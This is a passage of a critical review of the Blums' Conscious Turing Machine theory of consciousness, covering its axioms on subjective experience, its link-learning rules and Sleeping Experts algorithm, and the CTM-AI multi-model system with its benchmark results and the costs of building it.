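- **Unpacking Axiom:** when the CTM unpacks a chunk, this evokes a unique subjective experience. If the gist is empty, the experience is primal, "whatever it might be". Otherwise it is a fusion of the experiences that the meanings of the words in the gist evoke. The chunk's value determines how strong and how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, and the two sums in the auxiliary information modify this.

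They call the second a working axiom. From the two they derive a theorem: when the CTM becomes consciously aware of a chunk, this awareness evokes a unique, unitary subjective experience that fuses the experiences associated with the words in the gist. So if the chunk contains the sketch of a rose with its fused label, the machine sees the red and smells the scent. If it contains the sketch of the machine itself with the labels SELF and CONSCIOUS, the machine feels itself to be conscious.

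### What the theorem rests on

The proof applies the first axiom to attention and the second to unpacking, which together make up awareness. Both axioms assert that an experience occurs, so the theorem assumes experience rather than deriving it from the workings of the machine.

Even as a restatement, the argument for the theorem is not quite complete. One axiom provides a unitary experience and the other a unique subjective one. The theorem requires these to be the same experience, which neither axiom guarantees. Fusion raises a second problem. Blum and Blum write that a gist containing a word for pain brings back a pain the machine has felt before. But a chunk becomes a word as soon as the stage broadcasts it, whether or not all processors unpack it. If some did not, the second axiom gives no earlier experience to bring back. The Blums could fix both problems by assuming more in the axioms.

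A sceptic could also accept every definition in the model and still doubt that the machine feels anything. Suppose a programmer uses "experience" to mean a line in a log file. The machine starts a new line whenever all processors receive a chunk. When they unpack it, the machine adds the chunk's address, time and value, its two sums, and copies of the lines for the words in its gist. Each line is a single thing, differs from all others, builds on earlier ones, and has a strength and a sign. Both axioms and the theorem hold under this reading. A line in a log file is not a feeling, but only the word "subjective", which the Blums do not define, rules it out.

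This matters most for primal words, since all other meanings derive from them. The chunk behind PAIN1 holds an address, a time and some numbers, as does the chunk behind HUNGER_PAIN if its gist is empty. One may ask why the first should feel like suffocation and the second like hunger. Blum and Blum answer that the chunks come from different gauges, and that any two chunks differ at least in their address or time. But an address is an arbitrary number, and if a difference in time is enough to distinguish two words, then two moments of the same pain are different words. The Blums acknowledge that they have not yet defined similarity between feelings.

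Blum and Blum could say that the feeling comes from what the word does in the machine. PAIN1 comes from a gauge connected to the oxygen supply, it makes every processor look for a remedy, and breathing ends it. This is a reasonable account of what pain is for and why it is so disruptive. But they go further and write that the machine experiences it as painful when its processors have to drop whatever they "want" to do. The rules alone do not support that claim about feeling.

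In 2021, the Blums admitted that a mathematical proof would have to start from a definition of what it is to feel conscious, and that they did not yet have one. In their next paper, they called their definitions of consciousness "merely definitions". In the current paper, they say they aim to make a few reasonable formal assumptions about consciousness and see where these lead, as in mathematics. In the talk abstract *The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), a formally defined Theoretical model of Consciousness*, Manuel Blum describes the main contribution as "not theorems—though there is one" but insights into puzzles about consciousness.

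Starting from axioms is a fair method, but how much it supports these two axioms depends on whether they lead to a result that one could not simply have assumed. So far, the theorem is not such a result.

The Blums regard subjective consciousness as a consequence of computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) challenge that view in general in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated a tiny visual system, recorded the activity of its five cortical neurons in response to green light, and replayed the recording into the same neurons. Their replay device injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. If the light is green again, the device injects no current, and the neurons fire exactly as they would without it. But the device would force the same activity under red light, so the system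 no longer carries out the same computation. If consciousness depends on the computation, it should change when the device is connected, even though the neurons' activity stays the same.

The CTM's axioms refer only to what actually happens. If a similar device were set up to correct a CTM but never had to, the processors would still receive and unpack the same chunks, so under the axioms the machine would have the same experiences (assuming it still counts as a CTM). That avoids the paradox, but it makes experience depend on what the processors do on one occasion, whereas functionalists usually also count what a system would have done with other inputs.

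Others deny that a machine of this kind could feel anything. Blum and Blum name the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey as holding that consciousness requires a living organism. If Seth and Humphrey are right, both axioms are false for a CTM made of silicon. The model cannot settle this because its definitions do not specify what the machine is made of.

### Two kinds of pain asymbolia

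Blum and Blum use the labels to predict that there are two kinds of *pain asymbolia*, which doctors could check. People with this condition know that they are in pain, and can say where it is and how strong, but do not suffer from it. Blum and Blum argue that a young CTM that has skinned its knee suffers only if its sketch of the bloody knee carries both the labels SELF and PAIN. Either label could be missing, which would give the two kinds.

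Each kind matches an explanation that philosophers have already proposed. The standard explanation, which the Blums credit to Nikola Grahek, corresponds to a missing PAIN label. Colin Klein's corresponds to a missing SELF label, which fits a patient who described a pain as feeling like somebody else's. The Blums report that Philip Gerrans, in a recent review, found a problem with each explanation, and they suggest that there may be two conditions. If so, doctors should be able to sort patients into those who recognise the injured limb as their own but feel no hurt in it, and those who feel a hurt that seems to belong to someone else.

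In 2021, Blum and Blum had grouped patients with pain asymbolia differently, by their behaviour. Some showed no outward sign of pain and giggled when pinched, while others grimaced and cried out without suffering. The Blums do not explain how the two groupings relate.

The prediction needs neither axiom, because a machine without feelings could lose either label. But it fits poorly with the built-in rules. The Blums explain that people with asymbolia lack the motivation to respond normally to pain. In the CTM, processors respond to the value of a broadcast chunk, whatever labels its gist contains. If a chunk about the knee had a strongly negative value but no PAIN label, every processor would still have to stop its work and look for a remedy. To produce the patients' indifference, a missing label would also have to weaken the value, and the Blums have no rule connecting the two.

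## How do processors link up and learn, and what happened when a version was built?

A CTM starts with no links, so its processors can communicate only through the stage, one chunk per tick. Links gradually take over some of this communication. The Blums call communication through the stage conscious and communication over links unconscious, and give the example of learning to ride a bicycle. At first, the processors involved exchange most of their information by broadcast, and the machine pays conscious attention to all of it. As links form between them, riding becomes mostly unconscious, until the rider meets an obstacle that the linked processors cannot handle.

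Links also save time. Without them, a question and its answer take at least 6.25 seconds to pass through the binary tree, so a CTM could hardly stay upright on a bicycle.

Blum and Blum use links to interpret the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that babies are more conscious than adults. An infant CTM has no links yet, so it attends to everything its processors send each other. But it has less conscious awareness than an adult CTM because its model of the world is still poor.

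A processor could have nearly 17 million links, too many to record each tick, so in the current model processors keep no record of the chunks they receive over links. The machine therefore cannot give a full answer when someone asks why it did something.

### Which processors get links?

In Blum and Blum's 2021 account, a two-way link forms between processors A and B if, often enough, A asks a question, B responds, and A acknowledges the response as useful. The number of links between them grows in proportion to the number of broadcast chunks that either has acknowledged as useful.

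The current model has two different rules for linking processors. Under the main rule, if the stage broadcasts a chunk from processor A at one tick and a chunk from processor B at the next, A and B get a link. This adds one link per tick, counting duplicates, or 2^34 over the machine's life. The Blums compare the rule to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb's principle, often put as "neurons that fire together wire together".

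This rule requires no judgment of usefulness. But in the binary tree, an answer reaches the stage at least 25 ticks after the question, so the chunk that directly follows the question comes from a processor that had not yet received the question when it submitted the chunk. The rule therefore cannot link a questioner to an answerer based on a single exchange, unlike the 2021 rule.

Instead, it links processors that win broadcasts during the same period. Suppose two processors each win a tenth of the broadcasts during a ten-minute cycling lesson. At 8 ticks a second, the lesson has 4,800 broadcasts, and one processor follows the other, in either order, about 4,800 × 2 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 96 times, which gives them about 96 links. That suits the bicycle example, but a processor reporting a sore tooth throughout the lesson would get just as many links to the steering processor if it won as often.

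The second rule creates shortcuts. If A sends B a chunk over a link, and B passes the same chunk to C in that tick or the next, A gets a link to C. Repeated use can quickly shorten a long route. A chunk that travels over eight links creates shortcuts that each skip one processor, so the next chunk can make the trip in four steps, the third in two, and the fourth in one. The rule applies only to chunks from the global dictionary, which the stage has already broadcast, so passing on fresh sensor readings creates no shortcuts.

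The Blums start the machine without links because they do not know which pairs of processors to choose, and linking every pair is infeasible. They estimate that this would take 2^48 links, which counts each pair twice, but half of that is still about 140 trillion. In 2022, Blum and Blum compared a smaller CTM of 10^7 processors with the brain, treating each link as an axon, the output fibre of a neuron. Linking all pairs would take about 10^14 links by their count, while the brain has fewer than 10^11 neurons with at most one axon each. A fully linked processor might also need its own tournament to decide which of its millions of inputs to read.

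The main rule alone leaves a processor with an average of 2,048 links, including duplicates. The machine never deletes links. The Blums acknowledge that deletion matters in human learning but left it out for simplicity, and a processor can get the same effect by ignoring a link.

### How do processors learn from mistakes?

Every processor makes predictions, in a broad sense. When it turns raw sensor data into a chunk, it predicts what is out there, and when it submits a chunk with a high value, it predicts that the chunk matters. Each processor then corrects itself using feedback from broadcasts, links and sensors. The Blums call this cycle *predictive dynamics*. In their 2021 example, a processor that walks you to work implicitly predicts an uneventful trip. If you stumble and skin your knee, the prediction was wrong, and next time you may avoid that stretch of pavement.

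Processors also have to learn how large a value to give their chunks. For this the Blums use *Sleeping Experts* algorithms, a family of machine-learning methods for weighting the advice of many predictors, any of which may abstain ("sleep") on a given question. Normally a central procedure sets the weights. In the CTM, each processor adjusts its own. The simple 2021 version works as follows once a processor learns whether an earlier submission was right:

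- If the chunk that reached the stage was right, the processor does nothing.
- If that chunk was wrong and the processor's own was right, it multiplies its strength (the size of the values it gives) by 3/2.
- If both were wrong, it corrects its error as far as it can and multiplies its strength by 1/2.

Blum and Blum illustrate this with the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which fails for "caffeine". One processor holds the rule and another holds the spelling of that word. Suppose that they start with strengths of 8 and 1 and that no other chunks matter:

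| Mistakes so far | Strength of "caffeine" processor | Strength of "i before e" processor | Chance of correct spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.5 | 91% |

Each mistake triples the odds of getting the word right. The Blums write that the machine eventually stops misspelling it. This is true if the tournament is deterministic, but if it uses coin flips, mistakes only become rarer.

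The Blums mention only the promotion of the "caffeine" processor. As written, the algorithm also cuts the "i before e" processor to a sixteenth of its strength. This cut applies even to words such as "believe", where the processor is right. The processor can recover only when it is right and the stage broadcasts something wrong.

The multipliers cause another problem. The Blums chose 3/2 and 1/2 so that equal numbers of increases and decreases would not change the average weight. This works across processors. If two start at a weight of 1 and one goes up while the other goes down, their average is still 1. But a single processor that goes up once and down once ends at 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of its original weight, and after ten of each it has less than 6% left. To keep its weight steady, it needs about 1.7 increases for every decrease.

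Tripathy (2021), in *Implementing Blum's*, programmed a deterministic CTM with five processors at the Wolfram Summer School. The processors produced random numbers averaging 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the learning algorithm rewarded higher numbers, so processors with higher averages should have gained higher weights. Over 1,000 steps, the overall weight fell instead, as one would expect if promotions and demotions roughly balanced. In runs of 10,000 steps, the algorithm did not always give the processors the right weights, which Tripathy could not explain. When the numbers varied less, processor 5 did get a high weight, but the others still did not get suitable ones. This is probably because, once the best processor keeps winning, the content on stage is correct and the algorithm changes no weights, including those of the losing processors.

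The 2022 version is more selective. A processor raises its values if its chunk did not reach the stage but was more valuable than the winner, and lowers them if its chunk beat a more valuable one. This version gives no multipliers. The current paper keeps Sleeping Experts but says the algorithm has to be modified for the CTM, and it leaves details of how processors set values to the coming monograph.

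### CTM-AI

The Blums later helped to build a far more capable system with Haofei Yu, Yining Zhao and Paul Liang. In *CTM-AI*, existing AI models act as processors and work on a question in rounds:

1. Each processor receives the question, its own input and its memory. It returns a gist, follow-up questions for the others, and a score.
2. The system draws one chunk at random, favouring high scores. If the winner's score exceeds a threshold, the system returns that chunk as its answer and stops.
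3. Otherwise it adds the winning gist to every processor's memory.
4. It puts the winner's follow-up questions to the other processors, and links the winner to those whose replies are relevant enough.
5. Linked processors answer each other's questions and store the replies for the next round.

The main runs allow up to three rounds. Each processor scores its own chunk from 0 to 1 on relevance, confidence and surprise, and the chunk's total score is relevance plus confidence plus 0.2 times surprise.

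In one sarcasm test, separate processors handled the silent video, the sound and the transcript of a television clip. The text processor won the first round with a query for context, since the words alone were a simple command. The video processor's answer described one character as looking shocked and another as shirtless in the kitchen, and the two processors formed a link. In the second round, the video processor's output favoured sarcasm but included a query about the sound. In the third round, the video processor used the added information about tone of voice and correctly classified the speaker as sincere.

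Yu and colleagues used four benchmarks: MUStARD (sarcasm in 356 television clips), UR-FUNNY (humour in 992 clips from TED talks), StableToolBench (questions that require several online tools, which a language model simulates) and WebArena-Lite (tasks on working copies of websites). In StableToolBench, each tool had its own processor, with about six per question. In WebArena-Lite, three processors received the same page, one as code, one as a structured outline and one as a screenshot.

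The table compares CTM-AI with a single model and with the best of six other methods for combining models. All use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The first two rows give macro-F1, which averages performance on "yes" and "no" cases, and the other rows give the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Single model | Best other combination | CTM-AI | Model calls per task, single → CTM-AI |
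|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | 71.7 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 1 → 9.7 |
| UR-FUNNY | 70.8 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 1 → 17.0 |
| StableToolBench | 32.9 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 5.2 → 12.5 |
| WebArena-Lite | 12.1 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 7.7 → 38.2 |

*CTM-AI* reports state-of-the-art accuracy of 72.28% on MUStARD and 72.13% on UR-FUNNY. The single model scored 71.91% and 70.70%, so the gain on MUStARD is little more than one additional clip classified correctly. With another base model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, accuracy rose by 12 points on MUStARD but fell by 3.6 on UR-FUNNY.

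The gains over a single model are much larger on tools and websites, at 30 and 13 points. Most of that comes from combining several models, since the best other combinations gained 25.4 and 8.6 points. The remaining 4 to 5 points better measure what the CTM's design adds.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time on MUStARD. Macro-F1 fell by 6.7 points without repeated rounds, 5.6 without the competition, 3.9 without the exchange over links and 3.5 without the broadcast. Each part helps, but removing any one of them makes the system score lower than the single model, which receives video, sound and text together. On this benchmark, these parts mostly make up for giving each processor only one of those three inputs.

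Performance improved with better processors and with more of them. Replacing only the text processor with OpenAI's o3 raised the MUStARD score from 72.2 to 78.1, higher than o3 scored on its own, even though the text processor won only 22.5% of the competitions. On StableToolBench, going from 1 processor to 32 raised the average pass rate from 41.8% to 62.3%, but the last doubling, from 16 to 32, added only one percentage point while nearly doubling the number of model calls.

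### How close is it to the definition?

| Part | CTM | CTM-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2^24, all competing at every tick | Usually fewer than ten, chosen for the task |
| Gist | Up to eight Brainish words | English text |
| Value | Positive or negative | A score that is never negative |
| Competition | A tree of coin flips | One random draw |
| Links | From successive broadcasts and relays, kept for life | From a relevance threshold, kept for one question |
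| Learning | Sleeping Experts and other algorithms in each processor | New text in memory, with the models themselves unchanged |

The random draw uses *softmax*, which gives each chunk a chance proportional to exp(score/β), where β is a setting called the temperature. By the proportionality theorem, a tree would give exactly the same odds if f = exp(score/β) at submission and each node added up these numbers.

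This would not scale up unchanged, because a chunk with score 0 still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, whereas an empty chunk in the CTM gets a weight of 0. With β = 1, a chunk with the top score of 2.2 gets a weight of about 9, so against 16.8 million empty chunks it would win about once in 1.9 million draws. β would have to be about 0.13 for that chunk to win half the time.

The links differ more because those in the CTM build up with practice, which is how riding a bicycle becomes unconscious. CTM-AI starts every question without links, so it cannot show that kind of learning. The paper's main text describes the linking rule as having two-way links and a threshold that varies by task, but the appendix describes one-way links and a relevance threshold of 0.8.

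The system relies on the grades processors give themselves and does not learn from being right or wrong, whereas Sleeping Experts would. The grades do carry information, since picking a chunk at random instead lowered the score by 5.5 points on MUStARD and 6.1 on UR-FUNNY.

The results support the limited architectural claim that competition, broadcast and links can coordinate a few models without a manager, and somewhat better than several common alternatives. They do not test the Blums' main argument against a central executive, which is that nobody can know beforehand which processors a problem needs, because in CTM-AI the researchers chose the processors for three benchmarks and a retrieval program picked the tools for the fourth.

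The experiments do not test consciousness either. Yu and colleagues state that their goal is not to build conscious AI, and all four benchmarks score only answers or completed tasks. When a chunk scores high enough to end the process early, the system returns it without a broadcast. *CTM-AI* calls this chunk the "conscious output", but by the Blums' definition the machine never gives it conscious attention.

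### Could the full machine be built?

Blum and Blum call the CTM "clearly buildable". *CTM-AI*, which they co-wrote, offers an "early blueprint" for general AI and describes the CTM's ways of forming links, combining expertise and learning from feedback as "left abstract". That description is fair for learning, but the current rules for links are exact enough to program. There was a similar gap between Turing's theory and a working computer. Blum and Blum recount that he defined his machine in a paper on mathematical logic and only in 1945 produced an 86-page blueprint for a practical computer. Engineers built just a smaller pilot version of it.

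Storage would not rule out a full-size CTM. A chunk's address, time and eight Brainish words take about 66 bytes, and allowing 14 more for the value and the two sums makes about 80. Each processor stores two chunks per tick, its own and the broadcast one, for 2^34 ticks:

2 × 2^34 × 80 bytes ≈ 2.7 terabytes

One processor's data fits on an ordinary hard drive. All 2^24 processors need about 46 exabytes (46 million terabytes), or roughly 0.7 exabytes for each of the machine's 68 years. Half of the total is identical copies of the global dictionary. A single shared copy would take 1.4 terabytes and cut the total to about 23 exabytes, but the definition gives every processor its own.

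Computation is a harder limit if the processors are language models. *CTM-AI* makes at least two model calls per processor in a full round, and a test with 512 processors used about 1,022 calls and 931,000 tokens (word fragments) for one query. With 2^24 processors, a round would take about 34 million calls, or nearly 270 million calls a second at 8 rounds a second. A full-size machine would need much simpler programs for most of its processors.
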